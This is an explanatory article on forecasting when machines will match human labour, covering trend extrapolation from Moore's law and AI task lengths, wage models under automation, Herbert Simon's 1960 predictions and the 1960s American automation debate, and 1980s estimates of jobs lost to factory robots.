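# Forecasts of when machines will match human labour, and their use in economic debate

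## How a trend is turned into a date for machines matching human labour

Since about 1960, engineers, economists and journalists have tried to predict the year when machines will be able to do people's paid work. Many used trend extrapolation. They took a quantity that had been changing at a fairly steady rate, assumed that rate would continue, and calculated the year when the quantity would reach a level they associated with human ability. Some used computing power per dollar, others used the number of robots sold, and recent forecasters have used the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. Economists and governments have used these dates in arguments about jobs and wages.

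### The parts of the forecast

Every forecast of this kind extends a quantity, called the trend variable, to a threshold, the value at which machines supposedly match people. The forecast also needs a doubling time, which is how long the trend variable takes to double, and a linking assumption, which is the claim that reaching the threshold means machines can do the work. Forecasters often leave the linking assumption unstated, and no amount of data about the trend can confirm it.

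With a constant doubling time the arithmetic is short:

years to go = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The logarithm is the number of times the present value must double to reach the threshold. In an invented example, a thousand dollars in 2000 buys a computer that performs one billion operations a second, and that figure doubles every two years. A forecaster believes that a clerk's work requires one trillion operations a second. This threshold is 1,000 times the present value, or almost exactly ten doublings, so the forecaster predicts that a thousand-dollar computer will match the clerk in 2020.

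| What the forecaster assumes | Doublings needed | Years to go |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Threshold ten times higher | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| Threshold ten times lower | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| Doubling time of three years | 10.0 | 29.9 |
| Doubling time of 18 months | 10.0 | 14.9 |

A tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 3.3 doublings, however far away the threshold is. If the doubling time is two years, that is a little under seven years, so the method seems to tolerate large errors. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) cites estimates of the human brain's computing power that differ by a factor of 100, and even that range would shift the date by only 13 years.

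An error in the doubling time, by contrast, changes the whole wait in proportion, so it matters more in longer forecasts. In the invented case, a doubling time that is wrong by a third shifts the date as much as a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten. If the threshold were a million times the present value, an error of one sixth in the doubling time would have the same effect.

### Moore's law and how long a trend lasts

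Most of these forecasters took their growth rate from Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double every two years, or grow by about 40 per cent a year. Smaller transistors are faster and cheaper, so people soon used the name loosely for growth in computing speed or computing power per dollar.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, generalise Moore's law to the cost of other technologies. They model cost as p(t) = p(0)·e^(μt), where μ is the yearly rate of change. When μ is negative, the cost halves every 0.69/|μ| years. Their figures give a halving time of about 1.4 years for transistors, 7 years for solar modules and 35 years for American milk.

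Real costs do not follow the curve exactly. Farmer and Lafond assume that each year brings a random shock on top of the trend, and that the shocks accumulate. A forecast therefore goes wrong in two ways: the forecaster has estimated μ imperfectly from past data, and new shocks push the cost off course. With m yearly changes to learn from and a horizon of τ years, the expected squared error, in units of the variance of the yearly shock, is

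(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from the accumulating shocks. The τ²/m term comes from the misjudged rate, and it takes over once the forecaster looks further ahead than the data reach back. For transistors, with twenty years of data and a twenty-year horizon, the formula gives a typical error of about a factor of five in cost. That is 2.3 halvings, or roughly three years on the date. (Successive shocks tend to go in the same direction, which makes the true error larger.)

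Three years in twenty is a good performance, and the evidence behind it is solid. Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies from the data available at past dates, then compared the forecasts with what happened. They checked more than 6,000 forecasts at horizons of up to twenty years, and the errors grew much as the theory predicts once they allowed for the correlation between shocks. But they had first dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. The result therefore covers only technologies that are already getting cheaper, and the trend for any one of them could still break.

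Improvement in microprocessor performance slowed sharply after 2003. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reproduce figures for the yearly gain: 52 per cent from 1994 to 2003, 23 per cent from then until 2011, 12 per cent until 2015 and 4 per cent until 2018. Performance doubles every 20 months at the first rate, but takes nearly 18 years to double at the last. Someone who extended the first rate in 2003 would have expected ten doublings by about 2020, whereas at 4 per cent a year ten doublings take more than 170 years. Graphics chips, which do many calculations in parallel, kept improving for longer. Algorithms improved too. For language models, Thompson and colleagues estimate that better algorithms produced a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, compared with a 45-fold gain from more efficient hardware. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about chips while machines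 still improve as fast as predicted, because of gains that the trend variable did not measure.

Moore's law is a trend that lasted partly because companies paid to keep it going, not a law of nature. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe how the semiconductor industry built the trend into its joint planning. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since any firm that failed to keep pace with it would fall behind.

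None of this addresses the linking assumption. *Robots will take our jobs, but it's hard to say when*, a Quartz essay by the head of an AI research institute, challenges it using the example of the honeybee. Engineers had long had computers as powerful as a bee's brain, but nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could feed itself and build a home in the wild. A hardware trend gives a date only if the necessary software exists by then. Some trends measure something closer to actual work, such as the length of software task that AI systems complete half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Using such a trend requires a smaller assumption, but forecasters must still assume that results on test tasks carry over to jobs.

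### Four events that share one date

If all the parts of a forecast are sound and it gives a date of 2030, that is the capability date, the year in which a machine can first do a kind of work somewhere, at whatever cost. The machine may later do that work for less than a person's wage. The adoption date comes when employers use machines for most of that work. Wages or employment may or may not change after that.

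Forecasters often merge AI's capability, its deployment and its effects on society, which causes a good deal of apparent disagreement. Sarma and colleagues separate the three, and point out that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

Cost should be a separate step in the sequence. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) models the share of tasks that machines can technically perform as a curve, with a separate, later moment when replacing a worker costs no more than the wage. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which in this literature usually means AI able to do all or most economically valuable work.) The same trend formula can be used to date that moment. Suppose that when a machine first becomes able to do bookkeeping, an hour of the work costs $3,200, while a bookkeeper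 costs $25. The machine's cost must fall by a factor of 128, or seven halvings, to match the wage. If it halves every year, that takes seven years from the capability date.

People may keep doing a task long after machines become able to do it. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already perform, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation fell by half every year. Restrepo shows that the effect on wages depends on whether the last obstacle to automation is computing power or method. If computing power is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually as it accumulates, and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful but the method is missing, employers automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and the wages of the people who did it can drop suddenly.

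Electricity is the usual precedent for how long a working technology takes to affect the economy. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, according to research that Sarma and colleagues summarise. They doubt that the same gap must hold for AI, because software spreads over networks that already exist. The chatbot ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months. Their point is fair for access, but the adoption date concerns handing over most of a job to AI, which is a much larger step than opening an account.

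### Displacement and comparative advantage

Displacement, in which machines take over people's tasks or jobs, need not raise total unemployment. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that automation reduces the demand for labour by taking over tasks, but also raises it by making production more efficient and by creating new tasks that suit people better. Which effect is larger varies with the technology. Nearly everyone once farmed, but machines took over most of that work, and the farmers' descendants found other work at far higher pay.

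The harder case is a machine that is better than people at everything, including any new task. Economists answer it with comparative advantage, the principle that people can still be worth hiring where their disadvantage is smallest. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay on Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, illustrates this with a doctor and an engineer. The table uses the essay's figures for the value of an hour's work, plus an invented figure for the human engineer.

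| | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of computing power | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| One person | $200 | $50 |

Suppose a machine produces $1,000 an hour as a doctor and $2,000 as an engineer, while a person produces $200 as a doctor and $50 as an engineer. If the machine sees patients and the person does engineering, together they produce $1,050 an hour. If they swap, they produce $2,200. So the person gets the medical job, even though the machine is five times as good a doctor, because an hour of medicine costs the machine $2,000 of lost engineering and costs the person only $50.

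At these prices, the job pays up to $200 an hour. If appointments became more expensive, the wage could rise, but only to $400, because a fifth of a unit of computing power can replace the person and would earn $400 in engineering. Restrepo proves more generally that once machines can do all work and computing power is abundant enough, no wage can exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker.

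Comparative advantage determines who does which task, but it does not guarantee that the task pays enough to live on. If every figure in the table is divided by fifty, the person still has the comparative advantage in medicine and still gets the job, but earns $4 an hour, with a ceiling of $8. If food and rent have also become fifty times cheaper, nobody is worse off. If they have not, because the owners of machines are bidding for the same land and energy, the wage may be too low to survive on.

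*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives three conditions for that outcome. Machines must be able to replace people in all work, some essential input such as land must be fixed, and a machine worker must cost less to run than a person costs to feed. The argument uses a standard production function, Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ, in which output Y depends on technology A, labour L and capital K, and the wage is what one more worker adds to output. In an example where a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, the remaining 0.1 belongs to land. If machines multiply the labour force by ten while capital stays the same, the wage falls by 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage still falls by about 20 per cent, because the amount of land has not grown. Technology would have to improve by about 26 per cent to offset that fall. Epoch AI expects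 technology to improve fast enough to support wages for a while, but eventually to fall short as innovation nears physical limits.

Restrepo reaches the more optimistic conclusion that AGI would not reduce total wages. If some workers withdrew into a zone without AGI and produced as before, they would earn their old wages. In an efficient market, their departure could not raise total output, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much as those wages. This result applies to total wages, and workers in a particular trade could still lose badly. It also assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If the zone needed farmland, it would have to outbid data centres for it. Restrepo concedes that the proof then fails, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues are less confident, noting that the comparison starts from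 an economy with no automation, whereas today's workers start from a partly automated one.

The Noahpinion essay, first published in 2024, accepts the condition too. Its 2026 republication stresses that good jobs are possible, but not guaranteed, if something limits AI without also limiting people. A shortage of chips would meet this condition but a shortage of energy would not, and Smith favours some legal limits on how much land and energy data centres may use. The essay seems too hopeful in claiming that the value of computing power in its best use will rise without limit as society grows richer, and that human pay would rise with it. In Restrepo's model, that value settles at a constant, and wages stop rising while the economy keeps growing.

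### When a forecast can be scored

Farmer and Lafond could grade thousands of forecasts because prices come out every year. A forecast about human labour can be graded only if it names an event that an outsider can check and a date by which it should happen. "Software will do most of the work of British call centres by 2015" meets both conditions. "Robots will soon transform the office" gives neither, so nothing that happened in any year would contradict it. A forecast that machines "could" replace clerks by 2015 can't be graded either, because it might still be true if clerks were doing the same work in 2016.

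A dated forecast is then scored separately on each claim it makes: whether the trend variable reached the threshold on time, whether machines could do the work, whether they did it more cheaply than people, whether employers had adopted them, and whether wages or employment had changed. If a forecaster was right about chips but wrong about clerical work, the assumption linking the two was bad. A forecaster who named the right year, but whose trend did not describe how machines reached that point, deserves credit for the date and little for the method. The size of the error also matters, and a ten-year error is worse in a twenty-year forecast than in a sixty-year one.

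Epoch AI's essay puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence before 2045 at about one in three. A common measure for probability forecasts, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. This forecast would score about 0.11 if wages do not fall below subsistence by then and 0.44 if they do. A single result is weak evidence of the forecaster's accuracy, because it takes many forecasts to find out whether events given a one-in-three chance happen a third of the time.

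A forecast for 2045 cannot be scored in December 2026 unless the event has already happened. Until then, one can check only whether the trend variable is on its predicted path, which tests the rate but not the linking assumption. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that no AGI forecast has come due in a form that would show who is good at making them, and that skill on short-term, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. They add that forecasts can change what they predict, by attracting money or provoking regulation. If a government restricts software because of a forecast that clerks will lose their jobs by 2040, and the clerks are still employed in 2041, the forecast was wrong as worded, but it is harder to say whether it was a bad forecast.

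## Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast and the American automation debate

In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon was a pioneer of AI at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, and later won the Nobel prize in economics. His forecast is now one of the best-known failed predictions in AI. He also expected such machines to raise wages without causing mass unemployment, and argued the point for years with people who feared the opposite.

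### The ten-year predictions of 1957

Simon's first dated forecasts came in a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts. Computers could already solve problems that people had put into numbers and knew a reliable procedure for, such as scheduling a factory. Simon said computers were now learning to handle less structured problems, which include most of an executive's decisions, by using heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually find a good answer without checking every possibility. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs.

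Simon based his ten-year date on the speed of the research and on existing programs, though he admitted that successful examples were still very few. One program learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. Another, by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. Others designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers or composed counterpoint.

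Simon extrapolated a trend without specifying a variable to measure, a threshold or a doubling time, so his figure of ten years was a judgement. A review of Myers's *The Impact of Computers on Management* says the speech extended the rapid development of the 1950s into later decades. That seems right, though Simon relied on an impression of the pace of development.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once, calling the predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, according to Simon and Newell (1958), whose *Letter to the Editor---Reply* answers the three charges in turn. Muehlhauser (2016), in a history of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found other doubters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He also warned that people who forecast from past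 trends can't foresee sudden inventions. At a panel in 1961, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas with more memory. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how long everyone would have to wait. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704, but nobody has made that phone as intelligent as a person.

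### Dating and scoring the forecasts

Writers often date the twenty-year forecast to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to Simon's work of 1960. That year Simon published a book of lectures, *The New Science of Management Decision*, and a paper, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", for the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school. *Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems* lists three subjects for Simon's 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation*, and two of them have the same titles as the 1960 texts. The 1965 date therefore probably comes from people citing the reprint. The date matters for scoring the forecast, because twenty years from 1960 is 1980, not 1985.

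Simon's paper on the corporation contains two more forecasts with dates, both quoted in Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002). Simon wrote that it would be surprising if computers had not duplicated the brain's problem-solving abilities within a decade. He also forecast that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be able to take over every human function in an organisation.

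| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late, in 1997 |
| Computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | About thirty years late |
| Computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | Too vague to score |
| Most theories in psychology are programs or statements about them | 1967 | Wrong |
| Computers duplicate human problem-solving | 1970 | Wrong |
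| Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong, and in December 2026 still untrue of much manual work |
| Machines can replace people in every function of an organisation | Before 1985 | Wrong |

The chess result is the clearest, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. The earliest good candidate for the theorem is the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra that a program settled in 1996. The music forecast does not specify a number of critics or a standard, and Simon said in the same speech that a competent judge already found one computer's music interesting. Psychologists borrowed heavily from computing, but in 1967 most of their theories were still written in ordinary prose.

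Simon judged his predictions more generously. Langlois reports that in a 1994 interview Simon said they had all come true except the one about chess, which was off by only a factor of four. He had given that prediction ten years in 1957, so his correction was a forecast for 1997, and it proved accurate when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, that year.

### The corporation of 1985

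Simon's sentence about any work a man can do reads differently in the full passage, which Muehlhauser quotes. "Technologically", Simon wrote, machines would be capable of all such work. His next sentence begins "Economically" and lists the jobs that people would keep. In the terms used here, he was giving a capability date and denying that machines would then displace people from every job.

Simon based his reasoning on comparative advantage. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, he expected a firm to employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand staff. He likewise expected executives to leave investment decisions to computers and spend their time on employees' grievances.

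Simon worked out which jobs people would keep by considering what the human body and brain do relatively well. He listed flexible problem-solving, flexible use of the senses and hands, and the ability to walk over rough ground. Designers can make a machine work in a changing environment by making it adaptable or by simplifying the environment until a rigid machine can cope. Langlois gives the example of crossing the American continent. Explorers walked and climbed, while railway companies laid tracks so that fast but inflexible locomotives could run. Factories also simplify the environment, by standardising parts. People then do the work machines can't handle, where the surroundings stay unpredictable.

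Simon expected employment to move from manual tasks towards design, management and service. The corporation of 1985 would still have some workers doing manual tasks that were too irregular or too costly to automate, along with many maintenance workers, managers who planned more and supervised less, and designers of products and organisations. Outside the factory, more people would work in personal services, because other people are the least predictable environment. He also remarked that perhaps more people would be salesmen.

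Langlois, writing in 2002, finds that this picture holds up remarkably well, and it does describe the growth of the service economy. He argues that it should last because simplifying a task usually costs less than building a machine flexible enough for the original one, so firms will go on wanting machines that do a few things very fast. The computer maker Dell, for instance, let customers choose from a menu of parts, and its automated system could handle any combination on the menu but nothing else.

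The success of Simon's job forecast is weaker evidence for his reasoning than it looks, because he assumed machines that could do everything. In 1985 people repaired equipment and looked after patients because no machine could do those jobs at any price, so comparative advantage between people and fully capable machines was never tested. Simon was right, though, that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than calculation. Langlois's argument is also dated, since the most widely used AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose and use the same model to write, program and translate.

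### The argument that cheaper machines raise wages

Simon addressed wages in the first chapter of *The Shape of Automation*, since a worker may keep a job and still earn less. The economics blog Digitopoly sets out his argument, which begins with horses losing their work to engines. When demand for horses fell, their numbers soon fell too, because the supply depended on the market for them. The supply of people does not adjust in that way, so Simon treated the supply of labour as fixed and asked what would happen to wages.

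The model has one good, which people can either consume or save and use as capital. A unit of output takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital. The hourly wage is *w* and the interest rate is *r*, so using a unit of capital costs 1 + r. If the good sells for 1 and competition removes any excess profit, costs must equal the price:

w·a + (1 + r)·b = 1

Now someone invents a process with lower costs at the current wage. Producers can make a profit by expanding, so they compete for workers. Because the number of workers is fixed, the wage rises until costs equal the price again. The table shows this with made-up figures.

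| Process | Labour, a | Capital, b | Interest, r | Wage, w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.12 |
| Needs less labour | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.40 |
| Needs less capital | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10% | 1.34 |
| Needs far less labour, more capital | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10% | 1.70 |
| Same process, but capital is scarce | 0.2 | 0.6 | 35% | 0.95 |

In the second row, surprisingly, a process that needs fewer workers per unit of output raises the wage. All of the gain goes to labour, since the owners of capital still receive 10 per cent. Wages fall only in the last row, where the new process needs so much capital that interest rates rise sharply. With these figures, interest would have to rise above about 29 per cent before workers were worse off than at the start.

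Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning later reached the same result independently, in a more general model with several goods and kinds of worker. They found that average wages rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, which they say has happened. They also found that new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage, though some workers could still suffer large losses.

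The argument depends heavily on savers supplying as much capital as producers want at an unchanged interest rate. The economist Ben Moll commented on Digitopoly that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo had found that the result can fail when the supply of capital is less responsive. Labour is also the only fixed resource in Simon's model, so the competition for land that worries Epoch AI cannot arise. If a machine needs no labour, *a* is zero and the equation for that process no longer contains the wage. Simon had just forecast machines able to do any work, but his proof covers machines that help people produce more. It does not settle what people earn beside machines that can replace them completely.

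An average is also a poor guide to how particular workers fared. Akst (2013), in *Automation Anxiety*, cites a calculation by the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 per cent after inflation from 1969 to 2009. For men without a high school diploma, they fell by 66 per cent. Akst blames some combination of trade and technology, and also mentions the growing number of women and immigrants competing for jobs.

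### Heilbroner's ceiling on demand

Robert Heilbroner, an economist and historian of economic thought, believed that machines were starting to take over the sorting, filing and checking done in offices, and would gradually make human labour redundant. In March 1966 he reviewed *The Shape of Automation* in The New York Review of Books. Even if displaced workers could become psychiatrists or artists, he argued, there must be some limit to the goods and services that people want to buy, and therefore to employment.

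Simon expected the average family to earn $28,000 by 2006, in 1966 dollars. Heilbroner extended this projection to $56,000 in 2025, $112,000 in 2045 and $224,000 a century after he wrote, and said that without a ceiling on demand the economy would become "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied in The New York Review of Books that May. He trusted people, given a little warning, to find reasonable ways to spend $112,000. He wrote that his generation and the next faced problems of scarcity, and that worrying about automation drew attention away from poverty, population and the bomb.

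Simon has been right about this so far, as people in rich societies have kept finding things to buy. Even if people wanted no more goods, unemployment would not have to follow, because everyone could work fewer hours. Akst notes that the average American working week shrank by a quarter in the first half of the twentieth century. Whether everyone worked less or some people were unemployed would depend on how a society shared out work and income.

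Both men were wrong about the income. Simon's letter gives averages of $14,000 for 1986 and $28,000 for 2006, which implies growth of 3.5 per cent a year. (Heilbroner described the assumption as 3 per cent, but at that rate income takes over 23 years to double.) Akst converts the 2006 figure to more than $200,000 in 2013 dollars. According to the US Census Bureau, mean family income in 2006 was about $77,000. Consumer prices had risen a little more than sixfold since 1966, so this was about $12,400 in 1966 dollars, or 44 per cent of the projection. Median family income was about $58,000, a third of the projection after the same adjustment.

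Simon extrapolated this forecast from the growth in output per hour, which had averaged about 3 per cent a year since 1947, and assumed that growth would continue at roughly that rate. The forecast failed because American productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s. Much of the growth that did occur went to families above the median.

### The Triple Revolution memorandum

Heilbroner also signed the best-known warning about automation in the 1960s. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on changes in weapons, human rights and production. The committee concentrated on "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which it expected to produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour. More than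 five hundred American newspapers and magazines discussed the memorandum within about a year, according to Modern Age.

The committee gave no year for the end of most work, and said no responsible observer would try to describe the exact pace of change. As evidence, it cited output per hour, which had risen by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than before. It expected this growth to speed up further. Ben Seligman, an economist who signed the memorandum, calculated the effect on jobs in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary. Productivity had grown by 2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1947, by about 3 per cent until 1960 and by 3.6 per cent since then. With 60 million people in the private labour force, growth of 3.6 per cent meant the economy needed 2.1 million new jobs a year just to keep unemployment steady, plus 1.5 million for young people entering the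 workforce.

The memorandum mainly proposed guaranteeing every individual and family an adequate income as a right, on the grounds that jobs could no longer distribute what machines produced. It also proposed measures for the transition: 100,000 additional teachers a year, at least $2 billion a year in public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, and government licensing to regulate the speed of automation. Two signatories, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, thought these measures suited the old economy better than the coming one. The White House replied that it had already declared a war on poverty and had asked Congress for a commission on technological change.

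Simon named Heilbroner and Seligman among the "criers of alarm" in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who sat on the new commission, made the statistical case against them in The New York Review of Books in November 1965. Bell argued that the alarmists had mistaken changes in a few industries for changes in the whole economy, where productivity was still growing at close to its long-run rate of about 2.5 per cent. The economist Leon Keyserling replied that the most recent years were a better guide because their higher rates would probably persist. Output per hour doubles in 28 years at 2.5 per cent and in under 20 at 3.6 per cent, so how alarming the trend looked depended on the starting year. Keyserling's argument rested on only three years of data, and the slowdown in productivity growth in the 1970s supported Bell's view.

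Bell also cited a government survey of ten federal agencies where computers had affected 1,325,000 employees. Over three years, only 1,600 of them lost their positions to the machines, and 2 per cent of those, about 32 people, were left without a job. Bell attributed this to steady demand for federal staff, which a private firm can't count on.

### The 1966 Commission

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964 and asked it to look ten years ahead. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson of IBM, who took no part in recommendations about computers. In his introduction to the report, *Technology and the American Economy*, the chairman, Howard Bowen, acknowledged a fear that machines would eventually eliminate all but a few jobs. The commission rejected the idea that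 technology explained much of the country's unemployment, though it called technological change a major cause of job loss for particular workers. Its general remedy was enough spending to buy what a fully employed workforce could produce.

Events seemed to have confirmed the report by the time it appeared. Unemployment fell from 5.0 per cent in August 1964 to 3.8 per cent in February 1966, according to Conversable Economist (2014). Bowen credited the tax cuts that began in 1964, and expected the war in Vietnam to reduce unemployment further. The fall is good evidence against the memorandum's claim that the existing economy could no longer provide jobs. It is weak evidence about a future in which machines can do every job, which the Commission did not plan for.

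Simon's economics influenced the debate more than the date he forecast. Bell recommended *The Shape of Automation* as the best short study of the subject, and adopted Simon's description of himself as a technological radical and an economic conservative. But Bell reported that the Commission's evidence contradicted Simon's view of the technology. Any technology not yet in use was unlikely to have a substantial effect on the economy before 1975, and any still unknown was unlikely to be important before 1985. The microprocessor, invented in 1971, makes the second claim debatable, but both claims were far closer to the truth than Simon's forecast for 1980.

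The Commission wanted the government to employ people who could not find other work and to provide a minimum income for families. It asked Congress to study providing that income through a negative income tax, under which the tax authorities pay families whose income is below a set level. It also recommended extra education for disadvantaged people, a national computer system to match workers with jobs, and permanent help for families who needed to leave declining areas. The Commission expected jobs to remain plentiful, unlike the Triple Revolution committee, which had wanted a guaranteed income because it thought jobs were disappearing.

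A reviewer in The New York Review of Books that December admired the recommendations but thought the diagnosis evasive. The reviewer argued that if machines became better and cheaper at most tasks, extra government spending would not save people's jobs, just as it could not have saved the jobs of horses. The problem would then be how to divide income between workers and the owners of machines and land, and a minimum income could help with that even if fiscal policy could not.

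## Forecasts of factory robots and office computers in the 1980s

Unemployment in the United States rose above 10 per cent in September 1982 and stayed there through June 1983. News magazines were running cover stories about industrial robots, and the fears of the 1960s automation debate came back. Forecasters now had a machine they could count, so some tried to estimate how many robots American factories would buy and how many jobs each would replace. Others asked how computers would affect office work. Jeff Burnstein, who joined the robot industry's trade association in 1983, recalled in IndustryWeek's *That Was Then* (2017) that people expected robots to bring the next industrial revolution and thought "everybody was going to lose their jobs".

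### A survey of robot users

Ayres and Miller made the most detailed early estimate of the jobs robots could do in *The Impacts of Industrial Robots* (1981). They worked at Carnegie-Mellon University, the successor to the institute where Herbert Simon had made his forecasts. They estimated that the number of robots in American factories had grown from 200 in 1970 to nearly 5,500 at the end of 1981. These robots were jointed arms, usually used to weld, spray paint or load other machines. They repeated a sequence of movements that engineers had to specify in advance, so picking a standard part out of a bin, which is easy for a person, was extremely hard for a robot.

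The study distinguishes Level I robots, which were already on sale, from Level II robots, which laboratories were still developing and which would have a rudimentary sense of sight or touch. In April 1981 Ayres and Miller asked firms in the trade association what share of the jobs in various occupations each level could do. Sixteen firms answered, and the averages below weight firms differently according to size.

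| Occupation | Level I | Level II | Range of answers for Level II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production painters | 44% | 66% | 50–100% |
| Welders and flame cutters | 27% | 49% | 10–90% |
| Packagers | 16% | 41% | 2–70% |
| Inspectors | 13% | 35% | 5–60% |
| Assemblers | 10% | 30% | 20–50% |

Nearly three million people worked in the metalworking occupations most suitable for robots, in a sector that included 90 per cent of robot users. The survey averages implied that Level I robots could replace almost half a million of them and Level II robots about a million. Ayres and Miller extended these results to similar tasks in the rest of manufacturing. They concluded that Level I robots could eventually replace one million of the country's eight million operatives, the semi-skilled workers who run machines and assemble products, and that Level II robots could replace three million. They thought this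 would take at least twenty years. By 2025, they wrote, it was "conceivable" that more sophisticated robots would replace almost all operatives in manufacturing, who made up about 8 per cent of the American workforce.

The estimate is weakest where it extends from metalworking to all manufacturing. This extension doubles the figure for Level I and triples the figure for Level II, even though the study reports that more than half of the workers at risk were already in metalworking. The larger figure implies that robots with crude senses would replace at least half the operatives in industries such as clothing and food, but at most a quarter of those in metalworking. Yet the study lists fitting pieces of cloth together among the tasks that were exceedingly difficult for robots. Almost none of the firms that answered the survey had experience outside metalworking.

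The figures of one million and three million measure what this report calls exposure, the share of jobs a technology could affect, and have no date attached. The timings, twenty years and 2025, were judgements. Ayres and Miller did not project the growth in robot numbers to check whether factories would have enough robots by those dates.

Ayres and Miller did not expect a national catastrophe. Most operatives working in 1981 would have retired or changed jobs by 2025, so the main task was to steer young people away from welding and machining. A faster change would be harder to absorb, because between two thirds and three quarters of operatives were under 45, and barely a third would retire by 2000. Ayres and Miller worried most about the Great Lakes states, where metalworking was concentrated, and about women and non-white workers. They also thought office automation would probably have a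 more dramatic effect than robots over the same period.

### From robots sold to jobs lost

Knowing what robots might theoretically do at some point is of little use to someone planning training courses for 1990. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, made this objection to the Carnegie-Mellon study and tried a different method. The authors worked at the W. E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research in Michigan, the state with the most to lose from robots in car plants. They first forecast how many robots firms would buy, and then calculated the jobs lost:

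jobs displaced = robots × workers replaced per shift × shifts per day

Their interviews with makers and users of robots suggested that a robot worked no faster than a person, so it replaced one worker per shift. Few American factories ran three shifts, and a robot rarely paid for itself on one, so they assumed that each robot worked two shifts and displaced two jobs. They expected the number of robots to grow from about 7,000 at the end of 1982 to between 50,000 and 100,000 in 1990, displacing 100,000 to 200,000 jobs.

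The forecasts range widely because they extend a growth rate from a small base. Hunt and Hunt showed that 6,800 robots would become about 55,000 after eight years of growth at 30 per cent a year, but about 100,000 at 40 per cent. They therefore built their forecast from individual uses, such as welding and painting, in the car industry and in the rest of manufacturing. For cars they could use published plans, such as General Motors' plan to go from 302 robots in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990. More than a third of the 14,000 were to do assembly work that robots could not yet do reliably.

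They had several reasons to doubt the faster forecasts. Few engineers knew how to install robots, and small firms could not afford to experiment. The robot itself also accounted for less than half the expense. In one estimate they cite, a robot that loaded a machine cost $55,000, but conveyors, safety rails, lost production and other expenses brought the total to $125,000. Firms usually wanted their money back within two or three years, so this installation had to save roughly $42,000 to $63,000 a year. If it replaced two workers, each had to cost the firm at least $21,000 a year, even before counting repairs and electricity. Car makers paid some of the highest wages in manufacturing, so they could justify the expense sooner than most.

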